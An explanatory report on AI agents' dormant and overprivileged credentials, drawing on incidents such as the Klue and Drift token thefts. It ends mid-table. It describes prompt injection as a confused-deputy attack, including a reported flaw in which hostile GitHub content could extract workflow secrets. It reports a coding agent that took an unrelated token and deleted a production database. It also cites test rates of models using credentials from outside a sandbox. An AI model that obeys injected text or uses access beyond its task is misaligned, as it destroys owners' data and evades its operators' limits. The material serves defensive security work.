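# Dormant credentials and broad permissions in AI agents

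## Credentials, service accounts and AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on other systems through tools, which are ordinary software for tasks such as searching a mailbox, writing to a database or running a command. A tool works only if the system it calls accepts that the caller is allowed to act, so the agent needs a credential to prove this, such as a password, key, token or certificate. These credentials often allow more than the agent's work needs, and many keep working after the agent has fallen out of use or the person responsible for it has left. Backup jobs, web applications and scheduled scripts also hold credentials. They had the same problems before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for these problems comes from them.

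### One request, step by step

A sales manager might ask an agent to correct a customer's address in the company's customer database. The agent can get access through OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited access without handing over a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) allows an application to obtain access either on behalf of a person who approves the access or on its own behalf. In this example, the agent acts on the manager's behalf.

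Some time before the request, a page prompted the manager to let the agent read and edit customer records, and she agreed. An authorization server, the program that issues tokens for the database, recorded her approval. That record is the OAuth grant, a permission that lets one application act on another for a user or an organisation. The grant's scope is the set of operations it allows, here reading and editing but not deleting. The next steps follow a draft of OAuth 2.0 from the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server and presents proof of the approval. The server checks both and issues an access token, a usually short-lived credential. The agent then sends its request to the database with the token attached. The database validates the token, confirms that the scope covers editing, and changes the address.

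Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization determines whether that caller may perform a given action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority that a person meant to delegate. If the agent had misread the manager's message and edited the wrong customer's record, the database would still have accepted the token.

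When the access token expires, the agent uses its refresh token, a longer-lived credential, to get new access tokens without asking the manager again. The new tokens can carry the same scope or a narrower one, according to Datacadamia's *Oauth*, a reference page on the standard. So the agent may still have access after an access token expires, and someone has to revoke the grant to end that access. According to *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for developers, a user can do this at any time, after which the refresh token stops working and the agent must ask for approval again. Some authorization servers also replace the refresh token at every use. If an old one is then used again, someone has probably copied it, and the server can revoke every token connected with it.

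A credential's reach is the full set of operations it lets its holder perform, and the token in use at a given moment may permit only some of them. Parecki (2026), in a draft extension to OAuth, describes an authorization server that issues an access token for one operation together with a refresh token authorised for many. A reviewer who looked only at the access token would greatly underestimate what the agent can do.

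Many agents instead use a static key, which is a secret, such as an API key, that works until someone revokes or replaces it. The program sends the same string with every request. Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Stop Expired Secrets from Disrupting Your Operations* contrasts OAuth access tokens, which should expire, with API keys and client secrets, which can remain in place for years. A client secret is the password an application uses to identify itself to an authorization server, so a system whose access tokens last an hour may still depend on a client secret that nobody has changed since installation.

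Every credential also belongs to an identity. If the agent uses the manager's credential, the database log records the manager's identity. Otherwise, the agent may have a service account, which is created for a program and usually has no person logging in to it. Service accounts, with their keys and tokens, are a type of non-human identity, a term for an identity used by software instead of a person, together with its credentials. If an account can always edit customer records, whether or not a task requires it, it has a standing permission. Deprovisioning goes further than ending one session because it permanently removes the identity, its credentials and its permissions.

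### Dormant and orphaned

A dormant credential still works but has gone unused for a stated period. An orphaned credential still works but has no owner. The owner is the person accountable for an agent, its permissions and its retirement. A credential can be dormant, orphaned, or both.

| | Has an owner | Has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| In use | The agent corrects addresses every day, and the manager answers for it. | The manager has left, and the agent still corrects addresses every night. The credential is orphaned. |
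| Unused | The manager tried the agent in spring and forgot it. Its key still works. The credential is dormant. | The manager tried the agent, forgot it and then left. The credential is dormant and orphaned. |

Revoking the forgotten key in the lower row will probably affect nobody. The orphaned key in the upper row needs a new owner first, because revoking it would stop a nightly job that some department relies on.

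Security specialists have not always distinguished "orphaned" credentials from "dormant" ones. The security foundation OWASP, whose list of risks appears below, first titled an example "orphaned" when it described a retired service whose accounts stayed active. A revision, *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), retitled the example "dormant" and reserved "orphaned" for credentials whose owner has departed. It also added a case that the table misses, in which a developer or administrator sees someone else's credential while working, then leaves, and nobody changes it. This credential falls in the table's healthy category because it has an owner and is in daily use, but the former employee can still use it.

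The identity-security firm Veza, whose figures appear in Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*, counted an account as dormant after 90 days without activity and as orphaned if no owner appeared in personnel systems. The second rule can miss a credential whose formal owner doesn't know it exists. In one of OWASP's examples, the developer of a business-critical application leaves and a new team formally takes it over, but nobody on the team knows that the application depends on an access key.

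### Three kinds of agent

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* sorts the agents companies use into three kinds, largely by where they run and whose credentials they hold. Token Security sells identity security for agents. Its figures come from its own customers, and it publishes percentages without the number of companies or agents behind them, so the figures cannot be read as rates for companies in general.

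Agentic chatbots are chat assistants connected to company systems. About half of the chatbots that Token Security found had such connections. They include OpenAI's custom GPTs, Microsoft's Copilot agents and Anthropic's Claude Projects, which run on the provider's platform and act when a person types a prompt. Building one takes no code, and the builder typically attaches an API key or an OAuth token. In 51% of the chatbots' external actions, the credential was hard-coded, or written directly into the configuration, rather than handled through OAuth. The builder also decides who can open the chatbot, and anyone who can open it can do whatever its credential allows. Of these chatbots, 28.8% were open to the entire organisation.

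Local agents, such as the coding assistants Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, run on an employee's own computer. A local agent reads files, runs commands and queries databases with the employee's credentials and network access, so the systems it contacts identify it as the employee and log its actions as hers. Local agents made up 68.6% of the agents in Token Security's data. The firm puts the share with direct access to data sources, which include databases, knowledge bases and online data services, at 22.2%. Its headline uses the same figure for access to "production data", a stronger claim than the definition supports.

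Production agents run as services in a company's cloud infrastructure. They sort support tickets, approve expenses or respond to outages, and are often triggered by an incoming message or a schedule rather than a person. Since there is then no employee whose identity they could use, they need their own service accounts. Token Security considers this the better arrangement because a company can set the permissions of a dedicated identity, replace it and review it through its normal procedures. It also found that 81% of agents deployed with the large cloud providers ran on customer-managed frameworks, which leave the engineering team responsible for credentials. When a production agent passes work to several sub-agents under a single identity, each sub-agent gets all of that identity's permissions.

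Few organisations seem to have settled on a policy for agents' identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Both arrangements have drawbacks, and a later section discusses which suits which agent.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two ideas from the decades before AI agents underlie nearly all the advice on agents' permissions. The first is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the rule its classic form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reproduces the passage. Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do little harm when it fails.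 They added that fewer privileged programs then interact with one another, which makes unintended use of a privilege less likely. The argument applies to accidents and errors even when there is no attacker, which matters for AI agents because they can misunderstand their instructions.

The second idea concerns programs that act for somebody else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX, so staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

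The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, with no way to specify which to use for which file. He finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep updating the list. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon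 needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators.

The compiler had excessive permission, since it needed one file and had a licence for a directory. A narrower licence would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named STAT as the destination and destroyed the statistics, a risk Hardy warns readers to remember. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but users can still misdirect it within the permissions it has. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket whose presentation proves the right to use an object. Under that design, the compiler holds a ticket for STAT and the user supplies a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for BILL cannot make the compiler overwrite it.

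### The known faults of service accounts

By 2025 service accounts and API keys had produced enough incidents for OWASP to publish a separate list, the Non-Human Identities Top 10. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) explains how the risks were ranked. Contributors from Astrix Security, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca, all of which sell security products, scored each risk on how easily an attacker could exploit it, how bad the worst case would be, how common the weakness is and how hard it is to spot. They drew on breach data, industry reports and their own experience. The exploitability score assumes that the weakness is already present and that the attacker has the necessary skill. The order therefore reflects expert judgement about severity rather than how often each fault leads to harm.

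Improper offboarding, which comes first on OWASP's list, is the failure to remove an identity after an employee leaves, a service closes or a supplier's contract ends. OWASP rates the problem easy to exploit, widespread and hard to detect. It attributes the problem partly to the available tools for finding such identities, which rely on incomplete information that takes a long time to gather. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025), an article contributed by Astrix, reports that more than half of organisations have no formal process for offboarding non-human identities.

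Excessive privilege ranks fifth. The same article cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that attributed 37% of security incidents involving non-human identities to it. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10* cites an analysis of hundreds of thousands of cloud identities in which 99% had more permission than they needed. Such a common problem doesn't help companies decide which identities to fix first, but it does suggest that the usual cause is how companies issue permissions, with individual carelessness explaining little of it. Working out by hand which permissions an identity needs takes time, and a permission that is too broad never produces an error message.

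Long-lived secrets, seventh on the list, are keys and tokens with no expiry date or a very distant one. They give every other fault more time to cause harm. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* quotes a 2026 report by GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed secrets, which found that 64% of the secrets exposed in public GitHub code as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026.

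Several of the remaining faults make these three worse. Teams reuse one service account for several applications, so it accumulates the permissions of all of them, or they let a test account reach live systems. Other faults are leaked secrets, vulnerable third-party tools, outdated login methods, and badly configured deployment pipelines (the automated systems that build and release software). The tenth entry is human use of a non-human identity. For example, when an administrator does manual work under a service account, the log can no longer show who acted. Local agents have the reverse problem, because a program works under a person's identity and the log can't show which of them acted.

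Resilient Cyber notes that regular audits of non-human identities also establish a behavioural baseline, a record of what each identity normally does, which can be compared with later activity.

### Why the ratios disagree

Articles on this subject often begin with a ratio of non-human to human identities. Veza's figure is 17 to 1. The figure in Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* comes from a 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor. Otsuka and colleagues cite 144 to 1, from an analysis of 27 million non-human identities. A single Resilient Cyber article gives 10 to 1, 10 to 50 times, and 30 to 50 times at different points.

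The ratios vary partly because the sources count different things in the numerator. Veza counted service accounts, API keys, tokens and automation credentials. Palo Alto Networks counted machine identities, including AI agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which quotes ratios from 80 to 1 up to 144 to 1, also includes device identities in its definition. A single production agent with a service account, two API keys and a refresh token could add either one or three to the total, depending on whether the analyst counts identities or credentials.

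The number of human identities, the denominator of the ratio, varies just as much. In Veza's data, 824,000 identities without an owner made up about 8% of users in the identity provider, the central service people use to log in, which implies about ten million users. But 78,000 former employees with working credentials made up 3% of "all users", which implies about 2.6 million. Dividing the same number of machine identities by each total gives ratios that differ by a factor of four. Companies in Palo Alto Networks' report expect human identities to grow by 56% in twelve months. Hardly any company plans to increase its staff that fast, so "human identity" there probably means an account, and one person may have several.

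The ratio also depends on the method of averaging. If one company has 10,000 people and 100,000 non-human identities, and another has 100 people and 20,800 non-human identities, their ratios are 10 to 1 and 208 to 1, which average 109 to 1. The ratio for the two companies combined is about 12 to 1. Palo Alto Networks reports an average per organisation, which a few small, heavily automated firms could raise considerably.

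Finally, the vendors' customers differ. If the 144 to 1 figure is pooled, its 27 million identities correspond to fewer than 200,000 people, a far smaller workforce than the millions of users in Veza's data. None of these samples is a random draw from all companies. It is safe to conclude that non-human identities outnumber human ones several times over, but a rise from 17 to 144 between two vendors' reports is not evidence of growth. A ratio also doesn't show where the risk is concentrated. In Veza's data, 2,188 machine identities, about 0.01% of the total, controlled 80% of cloud resources.

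### What agents add

An agent can have every fault on the OWASP list, and it differs from a backup script in ways that make the old remedies harder to apply.

A reviewer can list the calls a backup script will make by reading its code, but an agent chooses its calls while it runs. Surapani and colleagues describe this as the change from earlier software agents, which worked with a predefined set of actions, whereas a language model turns a goal into a plan, picks tools from their descriptions and revises the plan as results come back. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential can prove which agent is calling but can't guarantee what it will do next. Kurtz and Krawiecka worry that a series of steps may produce a result nobody approved, even if each step falls within the agent's permissions.

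This freedom also makes Hardy's problem worse. The user's input at Tymshare was a file name, whereas an agent's input includes emails, tickets and web pages, any of which may contain text written to pass for an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the person it works for. A support agent that reads a customer's message and holds a credential for the billing system is in much the same position as the compiler at Tymshare. Production agents are the most exposed of the three kinds because they routinely receive messages from outside the company.

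Least privilege limits permissions to what a task requires, but a local agent's tasks change. It may fix a bug in the morning and query sales data after lunch. Token Security observes that an agent becomes more useful as its access grows, so the employee who sets it up has good reason to grant broad permissions. The employee may also turn on automatic approval after tiring of permission requests. These changing tasks and incentives make it hard to decide which permissions the agent should have.

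The last difference is who creates agents. Engineers or administrators have traditionally set up service accounts, but any employee with an account on a chatbot platform can build a chatbot with access to company systems. Token Security gives the example of a sales manager who builds a custom GPT with an administrator's key to Salesforce, a widely used customer database, and shares it with the whole sales organisation. Dozens of people can then act through a privileged identity that had no security review, and they may not know which credential the GPT uses.

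## How a forgotten credential leads to harm

A forgotten credential does no damage until somebody or something uses it. That can happen in four ways: an outsider obtains the credential, an outsider starts a dormant agent that still holds it, hostile text steers an agent that holds it, or an agent finds it and uses it for a purpose nobody intended. One credential can be open to all four, but a measure that keeps outsiders from obtaining it may not prevent misuse by an agent that already has it.

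### Four ways into one database

Suppose a sales manager builds an agent that answers customers' emails, gives it an administrator's key to the customer database, and drops the project after a few months. Nobody revokes the key.

The key is in the agent's configuration, and copies may exist in a code repository, an old chat message or the systems of the company that hosts the agent. An outsider who finds any copy can use it to call the database from another computer, without going through the agent. The database accepts any request the key's permissions allow, so the outsider can also do things the agent never did, such as exporting every record.

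If the agent still runs, an outsider may be able to use its key without seeing it. Agents often start when a message arrives at a web address or when someone opens a shared link, and some don't check who is asking. The next section covers how common this is. Anyone who finds the address of such an agent can ask for customer records, and the agent will fetch them with its own key. The outsider can do only what the agent's tools allow, which may be much less than the key allows. But the calls come from the agent's usual server, so a rule that accepts the key only from known network addresses would not block them, though it would stop many people who had stolen the key. The calls also reset the key's date of last use, so a reviewer who sorts credentials by that date would mistake the abandoned agent for an active one. None of the breaches described below happened this way, so the concern is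 based on the mechanism and the number of exposed agents.

An attacker can use hostile text against any agent that reads messages from strangers, including a forgotten one that still checks its inbox. A message might contain an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the agent becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. The attacker only has to send an email and doesn't need to steal a credential. Revoking unused credentials doesn't protect the agents that a company still relies on.

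An agent can also misuse a credential without any attacker. A coding agent that can read an employee's files can read the keys saved in them. If its own credential fails, it may try one of those keys, and the database will accept a working key even if somebody created it for another program. So even if the owner limits the agent's own credential, the agent can still use any other working credential it can read.

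### Klue, June 2026

Klue, a Vancouver company, sells software that collects information about competitors for its customers' sales teams. Its Battlecards product exchanges data with each customer's sales records system, often Salesforce. Customers authorized this through OAuth, and Klue stored the tokens. Anyone who got into the part of Klue's systems that handled these connections could therefore reach many companies' data.

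The attackers got in with a credential that Huntress (2026), a security company that was one of the victims, describes as long disused but still active. Klue had created it to prototype a third-party integration and later abandoned the project. In its public statement, Klue described it only as a "legacy credential", according to BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach* (2026).

Several reports put the credential's age at four years. BetaKit traces it to a limited pilot in 2022 and takes the date from TechCrunch, whose headline attributes the date to Klue. *Забытый доступ из 2022 года* ("Forgotten access from 2022"; Antipov, 2026) adds that Klue had issued the credential to an outside contractor. Without a month, "four years" could mean about three and a half to four and a half. The credential may have been unused for less time than that, since the reports don't say when anyone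 last used it for legitimate work.

Antipov notes that Klue also did not say why the credential outlived the pilot, whether it was a password or some kind of key, or whether the attackers took it from Klue or from the contractor. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a notice from the US brokerage industry's regulator, calls it a service-account credential, which is more specific than Klue's wording.

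The monitoring company Datadog saw the first suspicious activity at 12:56 UTC on 11 June (*Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances*, 2026). Huntress reports that the attackers, once inside, pushed a code update to Klue's integration system that could collect customers' OAuth tokens. Through this step, attackers who had started with a credential left over from one pilot gained access to many companies. Public accounts don't establish whether the old credential itself allowed code changes or whether the attackers found another weakness after logging in.

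With the tokens, the attackers could query customers' Salesforce systems directly. In *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft*, McCabe and Feminella (2026) describe what followed, using logs seen by their employer, the security firm ReliaQuest, which did not use Klue. Automated scripts first requested a list of the types of record in each system, then ran one query after another for almost 24 hours. In at least one company's system, they sent nearly a thousand queries in 15 minutes. Salesforce returns at most 2,000 records per request, so the scripts retrieved larger results in batches.

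Some of the queries failed. Datadog found that the scripts had tried to retrieve as much as possible, including tables that were too large to return whole and tables that the account had no permission to read. Least privilege limited the theft, because the thieves could not read a table that a customer had withheld from Klue's integration. McCabe and Feminella likewise say that the data within reach depended entirely on how each integration was scoped.

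The attackers seem not to have chosen which files to take. One file they took from Huntress was named after the payment company Stripe, but it held only a few dates and no payment data, because Huntress had installed a Stripe integration in Salesforce and never used it. The attackers did get Huntress's business contacts, price quotes and sales correspondence. At LastPass, which makes a password manager, they also took customer support records but did not reach the password vaults, according to Antipov.

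Klue noticed unusual network connections on 12 June and cut off access to Salesforce the same day. LastPass says it also learned of the incident on 12 June. On 13 June Klue revoked the OAuth credentials of all its customers, disabled its integrations and sent a general alert that did not identify which customers the attackers had hit. The response took about two days, but the attackers had needed only one to copy the data. Huntress warned that revoking an integration may leave open sessions running, which is one reason the order of emergency revocation matters, as a later section discusses.

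The extortion began on 16 June, when a group called Icarus emailed Huntress staff and gave them 48 hours to reply. Icarus, which said it had been active since late April, listed Klue on its website on 19 June and published data from Huntress and several other companies on 22 June. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* reports that Klue later told customers privately that it was in contact with the group, which had started deleting the data. The group's website had gone offline by then, which SecurityWeek takes as a sign that Klue may have paid. Klue reportedly also said that somebody had hacked Icarus, taken the stolen data and begun a separate extortion campaign. Revoking a token takes seconds but does not delete data already copied with it.

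The number of affected customers is much less certain than the dates. SecurityWeek reports that 195 were "allegedly" affected and that roughly two dozen companies had confirmed a compromise. The larger figure resembles a claim that Huntress recorded on 24 June and called unverified, in which a second group said it had data from the breach and named nearly 200 companies. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate the number of victims. The confirmed count is a minimum, because some affected companies may have had no duty or wish to disclose a compromise. Klue had given no figure of its own when BetaKit wrote about the breach.

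The Klue breach shows how a credential can outlive its purpose and lead to other credentials. It provides no evidence about how AI agents behave, because Klue's integration was conventional software that moved data between systems in a fixed pattern. But a production agent that updates sales records would hold the same kind of token, often on a similar vendor's servers.

### Stolen and deceptive grants

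The Klue attackers followed an established method. *Unpacking the Salesloft incident* (Foulger, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a group investigators call UNC6395 stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. According to McCabe and Feminella, the group used the tokens to query Salesforce and took data from hundreds of organisations.

Here the credentials did belong to an AI agent, but the attackers stole its tokens without involving the language model, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented the theft. Customers were using Drift, so a search for dormant credentials would not have found the tokens, except at any company that had stopped using the product without revoking the grant.

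Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) groups the Drift and Klue attacks with a November 2025 attack on customers of Gainsight, another company whose applications connect to Salesforce. In all three, the attackers used connections that customers had approved, so their queries often looked like normal integration traffic and caused no unusual sign-ins. Microsoft sells a product for detecting such activity, but ReliaQuest, a competitor in that market, independently describes the same pattern.

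Microsoft also describes a variant in which the attackers gained access without stealing a token. From mid-2025, they telephoned employees, posed as IT support and talked them through the OAuth approval page for an application disguised as Data Loader, a legitimate Salesforce tool. When an employee approved it, the attackers received a new grant with that employee's privileges. An inventory taken before the call could not have listed this grant. The data at risk depended on what the employee could read, and the grant could keep working long after the call.

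In 2026 attackers reached Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, through an OAuth grant to an AI vendor. Unlike a company's own agent, the program that held the grant ran outside the company. A company could find every agent its staff have built and still miss this kind of access unless it also lists the outside applications its employees have approved.

The clearest precedent for a forgotten application with too much access is a breach at Microsoft. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state-sponsored group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of some of the company's senior leaders and security staff. According to Microsoft, the attackers began in late November 2023 by trying common passwords on many accounts, and one worked on an old test account that had no second login step. They then took control of a legacy test OAuth application that had elevated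 access to Microsoft's corporate systems.

The attackers created more OAuth applications and used the legacy test application to grant those applications full access to mailboxes. A reviewer who checked only which data the test application could read might have thought it harmless and missed its ability to grant permissions to other applications. An assessment of what a credential can reach has to include any permission to create accounts, issue keys or approve applications, since each of these can be used to gain further access.

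### Text that steers an agent

Unlike the use of tokens stolen from Klue and Drift, an attack through hostile text requires an agent. The best-documented example here is a weakness that researchers reported, with no known victim. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (June 2026) described a problem with the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside a project's automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. These workflows build, test and release software, and they often hold secrets such as a key for publishing new versions. Microsoft found that the agent could expose these secrets when it processed untrusted material from GitHub.

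The arrangement is risky because public projects accept bug reports and proposed changes from strangers, and release workflows need credentials. If the model can read those credentials, a stranger can try to extract them through prompt injection.

The agent's reach matters much more here than dormancy, since the workflow uses its credentials every day. An agent that summarises fault reports doesn't need a publishing key. If the project runs it in a separate workflow without that key, an instruction can't extract the key even if the agent follows it. The agent may still write a misleading summary, but that is a much smaller problem.

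### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire production database and the backups stored beside it. Crane (2026), the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

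The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. Crane says it searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Somebody had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage volumes, including those with live data. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups were deleted too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

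The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, though sources disagree about the date. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives 24 April, while a report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. In a post published on 25 April, Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon".

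Early reports also overstate the lasting damage. PocketOS and its customers suffered a serious outage, but probably little or no permanent data loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes the loss of months of data and a 30-hour outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, still lists significant data loss. But on 27 April Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete, and reports that Railway promised new safeguards and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

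Nearly everything known about the agent's actions comes from Crane, who blames both Cursor and Railway and had an obvious interest in doing so. Railway's recovery of the data and its change of policy support his account of the deletion, but they don't confirm how the agent found the token or why it acted.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model writes such an explanation when asked, based on the conversation so far. This "confession" may be accurate, but it is not a record of what caused the earlier decision. A log of the files the agent opened and the requests it sent would be better evidence.

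The deletion required several faults at once. The agent could read a file containing a token it did not need, the token allowed far more than managing domains, Railway accepted an irreversible request without requiring a second step, and the backups were deleted along with the original data. Crane considers Railway's faults more serious because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. Hackread calls the credential a root token, meaning one with full authority. If Railway offered nothing narrower for domain work, PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent but could not have limited the token's permissions.

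How often agents behave this way depends heavily on the model. When Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). A company may therefore change its risk considerably by switching models, even if it leaves all permissions the same.

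### Which repair would have worked

Common advice about these incidents is to revoke credentials that nobody needs and narrow the permissions of the rest. The table applies each measure to the cases with enough public detail. Klue appears twice because the attackers used two sets of credentials.

| Credential | Dormant? | Broader than its task? | Would revoking it beforehand have prevented the harm? | Would narrowing it have prevented the harm? |
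|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klue's pilot credential | Yes | Probably | Yes, for this way in | Probably |
| Klue customers' tokens | Generally not | Varied by customer | Only where a customer no longer used Klue | No, but less data would have been exposed |
| Salesloft Drift's tokens | Generally not | Probably, in many cases | Only where a customer no longer used Drift | No, but less data would have been exposed |
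| Microsoft's test application | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PocketOS's domain token | Not known | Yes | Only if the domain work was finished | Yes |

Dormancy is the most plausible cause of the breach at Klue. The pilot was over, nobody needed the credential, and the company would have lost nothing by revoking it. Without it, the attackers would have had to look for another way in, though they might have found one. Narrowing the credential's permissions would probably have stopped the attack too, but this is less certain because it is unclear how the attackers got from the old login to the code that handled customers' tokens.

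Microsoft's test application is the clearest case in which either fix alone would have been enough. The attackers could not have used it to get from the test account to the corporate systems if Microsoft had removed it when testing ended, or if its access had been limited to the test environment. The dormancy column is marked "Probably" for this case because Microsoft called the application "legacy" but did not say when anyone last used it.

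The PocketOS incident happened because a token had excessive permissions. If the token had been limited to managing domains, it could not have been used to delete a database, however often it was used. The token's age and last use are unknown, so the incident is poor evidence that dormant credentials are dangerous.

Neither repair would have prevented the thefts of working tokens from Drift and Klue. The vendors' customers wanted the integrations, which needed to read their sales records. Narrower scopes could have protected support cases or price quotes, but a thief can still read any data that a properly limited token is meant to reach. Preventing that kind of loss requires making a copied token harder to use, for example by accepting it only from the vendor's known network addresses, as McCabe and Feminella recommend.

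The table includes only incidents that became public and were investigated, so the row counts don't show how common each cause is. It does suggest that revoking a credential is easier than narrowing its permissions, but that narrowing helps in more cases. Revoking an unneeded credential disrupts nobody, whereas narrowing one requires knowing what the agent does. But revoking unneeded credentials doesn't change what working agents can do, and narrowing limits the damage from theft, hostile text and the agent's own mistakes.

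The company harmed by a forgotten credential can't always revoke it. Huntress and LastPass had no way to know that a credential from a 2022 pilot still worked inside Klue, and only Klue could have revoked it. They did control how much of their Salesforce data Klue's integration could read.

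## Finding agents and deciding which are dormant

A company can revoke or narrow only the credentials it knows about, and no single system lists all of its agents. A chatbot platform lists the chatbots built on it and a cloud provider lists service accounts, but a script on an employee's laptop may appear in neither. The company therefore has to search several places and match the results. It makes sense to start with the places that explicitly identify agents and search employees' computers last, because that takes the most work and gives the least certain answers.

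### Where to look

The search can start with agent platforms such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, where an administrator can usually list the agents that employees have built, with each builder's name and the sharing settings. A company will probably need lists from several platforms. OpenAI's custom GPTs, the most common type of connected chatbot in Token Security's data, appeared at only 28% of its customers, and Microsoft's Copilot agents at 26%. Sales databases and project trackers have agent builders too. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) covers a report by the vendor Nudge Security in which agents of this sort often ran on employees' credentials and escaped the controls on computers and identities.

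A list of agent names doesn't show what each agent can access. Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, explains in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that a chatbot's access often sits in its tool configuration, where its users never look. Somebody has to open each agent's settings and note which credential it uses. Platform lists also miss agents that engineers run on their own frameworks and agents that employees build on personal accounts.

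The next place to look is the list of OAuth grants. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and Salesforce each let an administrator see which outside applications have access, and with what scopes. A customer of Klue would have found Klue's integration there. These lists leave out static keys, and they name applications rather than agents, so one grant to an automation service may cover dozens of agents that employees have built there. They also leave out products that employees sign up for with a separate password and never connect. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026), which appears to come from the security vendor Reco, counts nearly 1,000 third-party products with embedded AI that sat outside single sign-on, the central login that would have made them visible to the company's identity system. Expense claims may reveal some of these products.

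Cloud providers' lists of service accounts and keys are especially useful for judging dormancy because they often include a date of last use. Amazon's cloud, for example, records when a program last used an access key and which service it called. But an agent's account looks much like a backup script's, so a reviewer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as calls to a language model. If an agent shares its account with a busy program, the date stays recent even after the agent stops. Keys to outside services, such as a customer database at Salesforce, don't appear in these lists.

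Code and configuration files can link an account to an agent. A company can search its repositories for software libraries that call language models and for files that declare an agent's tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, and their configuration files list the connections. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the usual locations of these files for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other products. Some are in a project's repository and others are in the employee's user folder, so searching only repositories will miss part of the configuration. It will also miss scripts that nobody uploaded, and finding a script in a repository doesn't prove that it still runs.

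The remaining place to look is employees' computers, where Token Security found an average of more than ten configuration files per local agent, scattered across different folders. It also found that 9.8% of local agents used three or more identities. Companies often have a software inventory, but it lists installed products, so it can miss a home-made agent, which may be a short script with no installer. Network logs can show a connection to a model provider without showing which program opened it. They also miss laptops outside the company network and models that run on the laptop itself.

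### What to record

The search will find some agents several times. A service account may appear in a repository, the cloud provider may record when the account was last used, and a platform's list may show who built the agent. The credential's identifier is usually the best way to match these entries, since it appears in more than one place and changes less often than an agent's name.

| Field | What to record | A common mistake |
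|---|---|---|
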